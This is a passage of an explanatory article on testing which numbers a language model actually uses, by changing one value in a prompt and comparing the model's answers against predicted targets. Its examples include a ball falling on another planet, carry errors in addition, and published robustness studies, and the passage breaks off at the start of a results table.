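# Changing a number in the input to find out which number a language model is using

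## The question and the basic test

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It often answers arithmetic and physics problems correctly, but a correct answer doesn't show which numbers the model used. The model may have calculated with the numbers in the problem, used a figure or repeated an answer it learned in training, or picked up an unrelated number from elsewhere in the text. A changed-value test is a way to tell these possibilities apart. The tester changes one number in the input, keeps everything else the same, runs the model again, and compares the new answer with the one expected under each possibility.

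### How a model produces a number

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce 54 on one run and 45 on the next. Always picking the most likely token removes most of that variation, but it also hides the other answers that sampling could have produced.

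Numbers get no special treatment in tokenization. The four models in Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) give each digit its own token, while *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) keeps every number at or below 300 so that each stays a single token. Under either scheme, changing 12 to 14 is a small edit, but changing 12 to 1,250 may not be.

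Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. As a model processes text, it also computes internal numbers, called activations, at each layer and position. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from a run on a different input. If the answer then shifts towards the other input's answer, the replaced activations carried something the answer depends on.

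### A ball on another planet

Suppose a prompt describes a planet where the acceleration due to gravity, g, is 12 metres per second squared, and asks how far a ball falls from rest in 3 seconds with no air resistance. The formula is d = ½gt², which *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) also gives in its solution to a question about falling bodies on an exoplanet. With t = 3, d = 4.5 × g, so the ball falls 54 m.

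The 12 in the prompt is the stated value. The remembered value is the number that the model learned in training for the same quantity. *Pedagogical Implications for the Falling Astronaut Problem* (2025) points out that school textbooks often give g as a constant 9.8, and a model trained on such text will have been exposed to 9.8 many times. Putting 9.8 into the formula gives 44.1 m. Models do make this kind of substitution. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) assigned new values to well-known physical constants and found that models still anchored to the old ones.

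A memorised answer involves no calculation from the prompt's numbers. Under the strict definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), text of any kind is memorised if it follows some opening in the training data and the model produces it when given that opening. A model trained on this exact ball problem and its solution could write "54" without multiplying. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports a hint that this happens with school mathematics. Some models kept a high accuracy after the experimenters deleted the question and left only the story, and in the correct cases the models' reasoning was the same as for the intact problem.

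The model may also base its answer on another number in the text. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* inserted sentences from unrelated problems and found that models tended to calculate with the inserted numbers too. If the ball problem also included the irrelevant fact that the planet has a moon where g is 6, a model using the moon's figure would answer 27 m.

The original prompt already separates some of these. An answer of 44.1 would point to the remembered value, and 27 to the moon's. But a model would give the expected answer, 54, whether it used the stated value or recalled a memorised answer. Rerunning the same prompt can't distinguish these two cases, but changing g to 14 can.

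| What the answer rests on | Answer with g stated as 12 | Answer with g stated as 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value | 54 m | 63 m |
| Remembered value, 9.8 | 44.1 m | 44.1 m |
| Memorised answer | 54 m | 54 m |
| Another number in the text (the moon's 6) | 27 m | 27 m |

The predicted target is the exact answer the model should give after the change if it uses the number being tested, which here is 63. An answer of 54 is wrong, but it is more informative than most wrong answers because it is the answer to the original problem.

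### Solving backwards for the implied value

Sometimes the answer matches none of the rows. Suppose the prompt states g as 12 and the model answers 49.05 m. Solving the formula for g gives 2d/t² = 2 × 49.05 / 9 = 10.9. This is the implied value, the g the model would have used if it had done everything else correctly. It is halfway between the stated 12 and the remembered 9.8. We can write its position as a share, (12 − 10.9) / (12 − 9.8) = 0.5, where 0 means the answer follows only the prompt and 1 means it follows only memory.

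Language models can seem to blend remembered knowledge with conflicting information in a prompt, which is close to splitting the difference between two values of gravity. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models prompts based on textbook formulas, such as the formula for how a loaded beam bends, and had them return a single number with extended reasoning switched off. The prompts contradicted the models' memory through worked examples rather than a stated constant. The examples swapped the roles of two named quantities, so that a beam's width affected bending the way its depth does in real physics. On a scale where +1 is the textbook relation and −1 the swapped one, five contradicting examples brought the median score to −0.24. The same examples without the meaningful names brought it to −0.86. A median, unlike a mean, would seldom land near the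 middle if every answer sat at one end or the other, so at least some of the predictions were probably blends. The share of remembered knowledge in the answers, which Ma and colleagues call the prior weight, ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

They modelled the blend on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. On that scale, 49.05 m has a remembered share of 0.47 rather than 0.5. The choice of scale made little difference to their fits and makes little difference here.

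A single answer of 49.05 still proves very little. The implied value is correct only if the rest of the calculation was right, and it may not have been. A model that used the remembered value to two decimals, without any blending, and took 3² to be 10 would also get 49.05, because ½ × 9.81 × 10 = 49.05.

Repeated samples help first. If seventeen runs out of twenty give 54, two give 44.1 and one gives 49.05, the odd one out is most likely a slip. If all twenty give 49.05, a chance slip is no longer believable, though a habitual error is. Several changed values then separate the habit from the blend:

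| Stated g | Stated value used | Halfway blend with 9.8 | 9.81 used, 3² taken as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 m | 40.05 m | 49.05 m |
| 12 | 54 m | 49.05 m | 49.05 m |
| 14 | 63 m | 53.55 m | 49.05 m |
| 16 | 72 m | 58.05 m | 49.05 m |

Under the blend, the implied value rises by half a unit for every unit added to the stated value, while under the botched square it stays the same. Another habitual error, using the stated value but always getting an answer about 9% too low, would also give 49.05 m at first. At a stated value of 14, however, that error would give 57.2 m and the blend would give 53.55 m.

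The row for 14 shows why one changed value is not enough. The blend predicts 53.55 m there, and a model that rounds to whole metres would write 54, which is also the memorised answer. At 16, the blend's prediction and the memorised answer are four metres apart.

An average can hide whether a model is switching between two values from run to run or blending them within each run. If ten runs give 54 and ten give 44.1, the mean answer is 49.05 and the mean implied value is 10.9, although no run used a value near 10.9. The tester has to look at the individual answers to see that the model is switching.

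### Choosing the new number

Rival hypotheses have to predict different answers. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ensure this by putting two incompatible rules in one prompt and choosing an input on which the rules give different outputs. They classify each response by the rule it follows, or as "other" if it follows neither, which happened in between 0.67% and 5.10% of trials. They also swap the order of the two rules, since a model might favour whichever comes last.

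This requirement is easy to break by accident. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a collection of altered school problems in Bangla, illustrates number substitution with a garment that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white, 3 in all. The altered version has 3 bolts of blue. The correct total is now 4.5, but a model that answers 3 might be giving the old answer or copying the new number from the text, and the response would not show which. Some edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, changed one number in each of a set of published problems and found that around 10% of the edited questions kept their original answer. On those questions, a model that calculates perfectly would look as if it had memorised the answers.

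How far apart the predictions must be depends on how exact the answers are. Ma and colleagues, whose models were estimating, required a ratio of at least 1.25 between rival targets for many of their tasks. In the ball example, 63 and 44.1 are far enough apart by that standard, but 63 and 54 are not, which matters much more if the model guesses than if it does exact arithmetic. Lenient marking also makes close predictions harder to tell apart. The graders in *Using Large Language Model to Solve and Explain Physics Word Problems* (2023) accepted either 9.8 or 10 for g where the problem left it out, and allowed an error of 5% in the result. That is reasonable for a physics exam, but in a changed-value test it would count anything from 41.9 to 46.3 m as 44.1. A stated g of 10.2, which gives 45.9 m, would then be indistinguishable from the remembered 9.8. The remembered value may also not be a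 single number, since 9.8, 9.81 and 10 are all used, so a careful table of predictions has a row for each.

The new value should also be plausible. If a prompt sets g to 400 and the model answers 44.1, it may be correcting what looks like a typing error, and we still don't know what it would do with 12. Assistants are prone to such corrections in other fields. Under a scoring guide in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), a medical assistant loses points if it ignores an impossible reading or silently replaces it with a likelier one. Values of 12 and 14 avoid the problem because gravity differs between planets, and Jupiter's is about 25. Some tests deliberately use implausible values. Xudong Shen's task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes the prompt "Redefine π as 462" and then asks for the first digit of π, so a model that uses the prompt's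 value answers 4 and one that uses the memorized value answers 3. The explicit instruction shows that the value is intentional, but it means the task also tests whether the model obeys a strange instruction.

Changing the number should not make the problem harder, because a model might then fail just because the arithmetic is more difficult. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a well-known set of school problems with altered names and numbers, and found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals. Eight of the 20 models they tested did significantly worse on the altered problems, but in four of those eight the effect was no longer significant after they controlled for the size of the numbers. They measured size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem, so each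 extra digit adds about one unit. Changing 12 to 14 adds about 0.07, while changing it to 1,250 adds about 2.

*GSM-Plus-BN* keeps the number of digits the same when it changes a number, which is a simple but incomplete safeguard. Its own example changes 2 bolts to 3, but half of 3 is 1.5, so the problem now involves a fraction. Liu and colleagues made smaller changes, adding 1 or 2 to a whole number. They skipped years, ordinals and fractions, where even a small change can make the sentence nonsensical.

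### Changing every mention, and checking the wording

A number often appears in a problem more than once, and not always in the same form. If the ball prompt also says that gravity on the planet is "about 1.2 times Earth's", changing only the 12 to 14 makes the prompt contradict itself. An answer of 52.9 m would then come from the old phrase, because 1.2 × 9.8 is 11.76. The phrase has to change too, to "about 1.4 times". Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automate these changes. Their software extracts a symbolic version of the calculation from each problem, chooses new values within limits that keep the story sensible, and rewrites the text to match. It then recomputes the correct answer from the symbolic version instead of asking a model for it.

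Any edit to a prompt, even a harmless one, can shift a model's answer, so the control is a rewording that keeps every number. For the ball problem, the reworded prompt could be, "On a world where g is 12, someone lets go of a ball. What distance does it cover in 3 seconds?" The answer should still be 54. Liu and colleagues paired each one-number edit with such a paraphrase, which had to contain exactly the same numbers as the original. If rewording alone shifts the answer in a fifth of the runs, then a shift in a fifth of the runs after changing g is no evidence that changing g had any effect. Rerunning the original prompt gives a second baseline, which measures the variation from sampling alone.

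Rewording the problem can also help show whether a model memorised the answer or calculated it. A memorised answer may depend on the exact phrasing in the training data, in which case the model will get a paraphrased version wrong, whereas a model that calculates the answer will still get it right. A correct answer to the paraphrase is weaker evidence of calculation, since the training data may have included the same problem in several phrasings.

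### A changed answer and a predicted one

Suppose the model answered 54 when g was 12 and answers 58 when g is 14. The answer changed, but not to 63 or any other value in the table of predictions. If the controls are in order, this shows that the number in the prompt has some influence on the output, but not that the model put 14 into the formula. The new digits may just have changed the model's guess.

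Stolfo and colleagues measure the two things separately. One of their measures records only whether the model's likeliest answer differs before and after the edit. The other follows the probabilities of the two correct answers. Write P for probabilities before the change and P′ for those after it. For the ball, the measure is the average of two relative changes:

- the fall in the old answer, [P(54) − P′(54)] / P′(54)
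- the rise in the new one, [P′(63) − P(63)] / P(63)

Suppose the probability of 54 drops from 0.60 to 0.10 and the probability of 63 rises from 0.02 to 0.50. The two terms are 5 and 24, and their average is 14.5. If 54 drops by the same amount but 63 stays at 0.02, with the lost probability going to 58 and other wrong answers, the terms are 5 and 0. The average is still well above zero, at 2.5. Reporting the terms separately is safer for deciding which number the model used, because only the second shows movement to the predicted target. Small starting probabilities also inflate these ratios, and most of the 24 comes from dividing by 0.02.

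Researchers also make edits that should not change the answer. A ball that falls for 2 seconds where g is 27 covers 54 m, the same distance as in the original problem. This edit changes two numbers at once, so it is not strictly a changed-value test, but it detects a model whose answers depend on how particular numbers look rather than on the result they produce.

A model can also reach a target by accident. In *GeoLaux* (2025), the experimenters changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems and had people check each edit. Models almost never gave the old answer, and the experimenters attributed the rare exceptions to ordinary solving mistakes. One run that returns 54 after g changes to 14 could be such a mistake. If eighteen runs out of twenty return 54, and the count stays that high when g changes to 16, a mistake of this kind is no longer a plausible explanation.

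## What a moved or unmoved answer proves

Changing a number in a prompt while holding the rest fixed is an intervention. If the model's answer for the ball's distance shifts reliably when g changes from 12 to 14, but not in the controls, then the new number caused the shift, so the answer depends on g.

If changing a number changes the model's answer, the answer depends on that number, but the test doesn't show how. The model may have put the 14 into the formula, but the 14 may also have made the problem look less like one in the training data, or made the multiplication harder. The test measures the total effect of all such routes, which some experiments go on to split into direct and indirect parts. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model's answer is independent of the number.

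### The edit can change the method

Liu and colleagues state the usual intuition that a model relying on memory will keep its old answer after a small change of meaning, while a model that reasons will adapt. Suppose a model answers 54 when g is 12 and 63 when g is 14. It seems to have computed both answers, but it may have recognised the original problem and recalled 54, then failed to recognise the version with 14 and worked out 63. If so, the edit changed how the model got its answer, and the second run is poor evidence of how it got the first.

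Small networks can recall the answers to some sums and compute the answers to others. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer networks from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had been given random wrong answers. For instance, 3012 + 2473 had the answer 7143 instead of 5485. By the end of training, the networks reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly, and they also got the first digit right on nearly all the sums they had never seen. So a tester who changed one number in 3012 + 2473 would usually see the output go from a recalled answer to a computed one.

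The recall is visible here only because the stored answers are wrong. A model that has memorised a published test has mostly memorised correct answers. Both of its runs would then be right, and its outputs would look the same as if it had computed every answer.

Du and colleagues also read off the answer that each layer's activations would give if the network stopped there. On the corrupted sums, one layer before the end, this readout matched the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorised answer about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The networks therefore did at least part of the addition and then overrode the result. Du and colleagues suggest that small edits may disrupt memorisation so easily in large models because the computed result is already there and comes out when recall fails. The experiment shows that the switch can happen, but the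 networks were tiny and wrote no chain of thought, so it doesn't show how often the switch happens in a large model.

Testers would benefit from an internal sign of recall that they could check on the original run. Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction in a model's activations, meaning a fixed pattern that can be more or less present, governs the interplay between reasoning and recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning inputs from recall inputs, but examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. If it doesn't, a recall detector built for one version of a model can't simply be reused on the next.

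### When the answer stays at 54

Sometimes changing the number hardly changes the correct answer. If the question asks for whole metres, increasing g from 12 to 12.1 raises the exact distance from 54 to 54.45, so a model that uses g correctly still writes 54.

An edit can also change the probabilities without changing the most likely answer. Suppose the edit to 14 raises the probability of 63 from almost zero to 0.05, while 54 remains far more likely. If the model always picks the most likely token, its answer won't change. With sampling, 63 will appear occasionally, but there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in twenty runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Twenty unmoved answers can therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

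Redundancy, where two or more sources are each sufficient for the same answer, is harder to deal with. Suppose a problem about a ball on Earth states that g is 9.8, and the model uses the stated value. If the tester deletes the statement, the model uses 9.8 from memory instead, and the answer stays at 44.1. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the statement the first time. Replacing the 9.8 with 12 would have changed the answer, showing that the model depended on the stated value.

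*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a long-debated example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same time, removing just one throw still leaves the bottle broken, so neither throw seems to matter. This is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise, it is called preemption, which is the pattern in the Earth problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about experiments on networks. If behaviour stays the same after an intervention, the altered part may still have played a role.

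Preemption does occur inside language models. GPT-2, an early language model, has attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that copy a person's name into the answer, and backup heads that take over when experimenters disable the first group. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that when each head was scored alone, the backups appeared to matter more than the primary heads, scoring 0.74 against 0.14. When other heads were kept from compensating, the primary heads scored higher, at 1.16 against 0.60. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations and the same effects when removed singly, and differ only when the primary component is also removed.

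Overdetermination is less well documented. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in large language models, where several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has some effect. But text often repeats numbers, and these repetitions are an obvious place to look for overdetermination.

### Three mentions and a majority vote

Suppose the ball prompt gives g as 12 three times, in the description, in a data table and in the question, and the model uses whichever value appears most often. Changing any one mention to 14 doesn't change the answer, because 12 still appears twice. Changing any two to 14 changes the answer to 63. A tester who edits one mention at a time would conclude that all three are irrelevant, even though the model gets its value of g only from them.

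| Mentions changed from 12 to 14 | Model takes the majority | Model takes the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 m | 54 m |
| Any one | 54 m | 57 m |
| Any two | 63 m | 60 m |
| All three | 63 m | 63 m |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a way to divide the credit among the mentions. A mention's Shapley value is how far the answer moves when that mention is changed, averaged over every order in which the mentions could be changed one after another. With three mentions there are six orders. Under the majority rule, the answer moves by 9 m at the second change, whichever mention that is. Each mention comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 9 × 2/6 = 3 m, or one third of the total.

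In general, let v(S) be the movement of the answer after changing the set of mentions S, out of n mentions in all. The Shapley value of mention i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of mentions in S. For the first mention, those sets are the empty set, the second mention alone, the third alone, and the second and third together. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding the first mention to each moves the answer by 0, 9, 9 and 0 m. The weighted sum is again 3 m.

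The Shapley values fix the mistake of scoring all three mentions at zero, but they don't identify the rule, because any rule that treats the mentions alike gives each of them a third of the total change. If a model averages the three mentions, its answer moves by 3 m at every step, so each mention again gets 3 m. The table of joint changes separates the two rules, so it is worth reporting alongside the Shapley values.

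The number of possible joint changes grows quickly, though. If each mention can be changed or left alone, three mentions give eight combinations and twenty give more than a million, so in practice testers sample combinations or test only likely groups. Changing only some of the mentions also makes the prompt contradict itself. The test then shows which mentions the model relies on when they disagree, and the model may treat a consistent prompt differently.

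### Reaching 63 by another method

Even an answer that exactly matches the prediction, the best result a changed-value test can give, doesn't show that the model multiplied ½ by 14 by 3². The model could have found the ball's final speed, 14 × 3 = 42 m/s, halved it to get the average speed and multiplied by 3 seconds. It could have used Galileo's rule that the distances covered in successive seconds are in the ratio 1:3:5, which gives 7 + 21 + 35. Or it could have recalled the old answer and scaled it, 54 × 14/12. All four methods give 63, and they agree for every other value of g.

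Even in simple addition, a moved answer doesn't show which method the model used. People who add on paper go column by column and carry. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by combining positions on it. *a geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes an addition module that solves several small remainder problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately computes that the sum is even, that it leaves 4 when divided by 5, and that it ends in 4. Together, such facts single out 14. Changing the 8 to a 9 would move the answer to 15, just as it would if the model carried.

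Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two procedures in small networks trained on the same task. The task was addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, except that their clock had 59 hours. Both kinds of network place the numbers around a circle. The Clock networks add the two angles. The Pizza networks take the midpoint between the two positions and determine which slice of the disc it falls in. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the scores on one circle are

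- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score doesn't involve c. It scales all the candidates equally, so unless it is zero the same c comes out on top.

The scores do differ, because the Pizza network is less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the distance between the inputs fully determines the score of the correct answer, to 1, where the distance has no effect. The result was 0.17 for their typical Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. A tester who records the probabilities, not just the final answer, may therefore be able to tell the procedures apart without examining the network's internals.

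Whether these count as different procedures depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract method. In both, groups of neurons each narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct one. That resembles the remainder arithmetic in Goodfire's module. The claim that a model computes as we do can therefore be tested only once the level is specified. A run of correct targets is good evidence for the claim at the coarsest level, that the output follows the formula, but hardly any evidence that the model carries digits as we do.

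The parts of a model that produce the answer can vary too. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of one small language model that differed only in their random starting point. All ten were 91 to 99% accurate at picking the right name to finish a sentence. A single attention head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest set the search found in the last run had five. Within one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100% for most of training, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%.

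### Landing on some other number

If the new answer is neither the old one nor the predicted target, solving backwards for the value it implies and then looking for that value in the text can produce a convincing but false match when the arithmetic is harder.

Suppose a problem adds 32 apples to 45 and also mentions 64 pears, and the model correctly answers 77. The tester changes 32 to 54, and the model answers 109 instead of 99. Solving backwards gives 109 − 45 = 64, so the model may have used the number of pears. But it could also have added 45 and 54 and carried a 1 by mistake, because the units add up to 9, just short of a carry.

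Mistakes like this are common. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of the time on the addition of long numbers, and all did poorly as the numbers grew. Most of the errors were either a wrong carry in a column where the digits add up to 9 or 10, or a shift of one number relative to the other, as if 1,250 + 36 were 1,250 + 360. These two slips made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Both produce a neat implied value that the model never read.

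Carry errors can also make two sums with the same number of digits differ in difficulty. These errors largely fit a model in which each borderline column goes wrong independently with probability p, so a sum with n such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The sum 2,345 + 2,222 has no borderline columns, while 2,345 + 7,654 has four. If p were 5%, carry errors would spoil none of the answers to the first sum and about 19% of the answers to the second.

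The tester can fix this by changing the suspected source as well. If the tester keeps the 54 apples and changes the 64 pears to 71, a model that uses the pears should now answer 116, while a model making a carry error should still answer 109.

### Mechanisms that agree on every allowed change

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a general limit behind several of these failures. If two mechanisms respond identically to every change a test allows, the test gives them the same score. The proof is that the score is a function of the list of allowed changes and the model's response to each, so identical lists give identical scores. The paper applies the theorem to tests of whether a model's written reasoning really produces its answer, but the proof doesn't depend on that case. Running more trials or using a cleverer statistic won't help if the list stays the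 same.

Much depends on which changes the test allows. If the ball always falls for 3 seconds, a model that knows the formula and a model that has only learned "multiply g by 4.5" agree for every g. Changing the time to 2 seconds separates them at once. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, work out how many changes such a separation takes. Suppose the model's answer has the form

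d = k × gᵃ × tᵇ

In the correct formula, the exponent of g is a = 1 and the exponent of t is b = 2. A model that uses a remembered value of g has a = 0 and b = 2, and a model that recites a memorised answer has a = 0 and b = 0. Changing g measures only a, however large the change. If the answer doesn't move, the tester can't tell a remembered value from a memorised answer without already knowing which numbers to expect from each. Changing t distinguishes them, because only the model using a remembered value of g responds to t. For answers of this form, testing n inputs takes at least n changes, each adding information the others don't.

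The same algebra shows a weakness in edits that don't change the correct answer, such as the fall of 2 seconds where g is 27. Every model with b = 2a passes that test, including one that outputs 54 whatever the prompt contains.

Khanbayov and colleagues tested this on three models that answer questions about video. Each clip showed a droplet falling past a ruler. They relabelled the ruler so that its marks stood for half or twice the real distance, which should have halved or doubled the reported speed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported about 0.8 times the original speed in both cases. That result could come from a model that follows the droplet but ignores the ruler, or from one that ignores the video. Resizing the picture, ruler included, should distinguish the two, because a model that follows only the droplet would report a different speed. Qwen's answers again changed little, which is consistent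 with a model giving a nearly constant answer, although its responses were too irregular for any single set of exponents to fit.

They also calculated that a model could score a third without watching the video, by always giving the same reading, because the three ruler labels appeared equally often. All three models scored lower, at 0 of 243, 1 of 240 and 0 of 243. When told to ignore the video and repeat a reading that was correct for one of the labels, each scored exactly a third. The same kind of baseline matters for a ball test that mixes original and altered prompts equally, because a model that repeats a memorised 54 scores 50% without computing anything.

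Some pairs of methods give the same answer for every input, so changing the input can't show which one a model is using. For example, the average-speed method gives the same distance as the formula for all values of g and t. He and colleagues built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of trials on the inputs and outputs at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units took about four trials. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the corresponding point about testing a model's values from its behaviour: activations can distinguish two candidates, provided they compute differently inside.

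### What varied inputs still rule out

The theorem applies to mechanisms that give the same answer on every input the test allows, and a broad test leaves few of those. Suppose the test uses 200 values of g, from 5.0 to 24.9, and 20 values of t. If a model gets all 4,000 combinations right, it isn't using a fixed 9.8 for g or always multiplying by 4.5, and it can't be reciting memorised answers unless nearly all 4,000 were in its training data. The test doesn't rule out the average-speed method, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct distances.

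Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, defend behavioural testing on similar grounds. Their subject is whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that the practical questions are whether we can predict a model and when we should trust it, and that answering them requires observing the model in many kinds of situation. They add that internal evidence can be ambiguous too. A classifier that reads "true" from a model's activations may not show whether the model believes a statement or merely accepts it for some practical purpose. Acceptance may change with the practical stakes but belief should not, so the way to tell them apart is to vary the stakes and observe what the model does.

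This reply is strong as long as the tested inputs resemble those the model will receive later. Outside that range, the mechanism starts to matter for prediction. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two inputs. A Clock network cut down the same way showed no such pattern. The intact networks' correct answers alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

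Friedman and Duede want to keep internal methods, and they use a case from neuroscience to show how behavioural and internal evidence can work together. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Biologists had studied how these fish respond to signals that covered the whole fish. Watching the fish hunt showed that prey produce much narrower signals, so the biologists applied narrow signals and found an internal filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

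For the falling ball, a tester could first vary the prompts to narrow the candidates to the formula and the average-speed method. Only the average-speed method needs the final speed, which is 42 m/s when g is 14. If the tester could then find activations that carry the 42 and change them to carry 48, a model using the average-speed method should answer 72 m.

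## Arithmetic problems with changed numbers

School arithmetic suits the changed-value test because the correct answer to an altered problem is easy to recompute. Some experimenters report how far a model's average accuracy falls when the numbers change. Others record whether the model answered each altered problem with a particular number, usually the answer to the original problem. A fall in accuracy shows only that the model made more mistakes. To find out which number it used on a problem, experimenters have to look at the wrong answer it gave.

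### Total and direct effects

In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning with Language Models*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) gave these tests a formal basis. They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first can change the second. A word problem has numbers, N, and a text template, T. The template contains the operations, O, such as division, and the surface wording, S, such as whether the story is about candies or classrooms. The numbers and operations determine the correct result, G. The model's answer is R.

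When a model does the calculation, the numbers (N) affect its answer (R) through the correct result (G), along the path N → G → R. The numbers may also affect the answer directly, along N → R. For example, a model may get 100 + 100 right partly because 100 is a familiar number.

To separate the two paths, Stolfo and colleagues draw new numbers, n′, in two ways. P and P′ are again the model's probabilities before and after the edit, δ measures how much they differ, and E is the average over many draws.

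- Total effect: TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from P(N)
- Direct effect: DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from P(N | G)

For the total effect, the new numbers can be any in the test's range, so the correct result usually changes. For the direct effect, the new numbers must give the same correct result as the old ones, which blocks the path through G. If δ records only whether the model's most likely answer changed, each effect is the share of edits that changed it.

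In one pair of problems for the total effect, Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends, and then 35 candies among 5. The correct answer goes from 3 to 7. In a pair for the direct effect, a school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each, and then 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each. The correct answer is 130 both times. Three imaginary models show why it takes both kinds of pair:

| Model | Candies (3 becomes 7) | Classrooms (130 stays 130) |
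|---|---|---|
| Calculates correctly | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Repeats a memorised answer to each story | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Guesses from the look of the numbers | Answer changes | Answer changes |

Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT models, from a cut-down GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 Davinci-003. They used 437 templates with two numbers each. They rewrote every question as a statement that stops just before the answer, so the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

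The larger models without instruction training did well when judged by probabilities. The total effect was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX (20 billion). But these models' most likely answer changed almost as often after edits that kept the correct result as after edits that altered it. Only the GPT-3 Davinci models showed a large gap on that measure. Davinci-003 still changed its answer after 17% of the edits that kept the correct result, and after 87% of them on problems with three numbers.

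Ordinary mistakes could produce an 87% direct effect even if the model isn't using a shortcut. Suppose a model independently gets each version of a problem right with probability a, and its wrong answers never coincide. Its two answers then agree only when both are right, so the answer changes with probability 1 − a². An accuracy of 91% gives a direct effect of 17%, and an accuracy of 36% gives 87%. Some edits also change the difficulty of the multiplication, as with 65 × 2 and 13 × 10. The direct effect is a good measure of unreliability, but it doesn't show that a familiar number caused the errors.

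A few months earlier, the Google team behind Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science, had run an informal version of the test. They took 20 problems that Minerva had solved, changed the wording or numbers by hand, and compared its accuracy before and after. Minerva was not clearly more accurate on the originals, which the team took as a sign of little memorisation. But the sample was small. If Minerva had memorised one in ten of the problems it solved, a random 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

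### How often the old answer comes back

Liu and colleagues counted old answers directly. They took their problems from MGSM, a set of 250 school problems in English and ten other languages. They tested three distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

These models could often solve MGSM problems with no written reasoning. They might have been calculating internally, or they might have remembered the answers. To find out which, Liu and colleagues kept only the problems that a model got right at least once in ten attempts with its reasoning left empty, selecting them separately for each model and language. Then they made their small one-number edit to each problem and ran the edited version ten times. An edited problem counted as a match if any of the ten answers was the correct answer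 to the original problem. They did this once with the reasoning left empty and once with the models free to write it.

| Model | English, no reasoning | English, with reasoning | Mean of 11 languages, no reasoning | Mean of 11 languages, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
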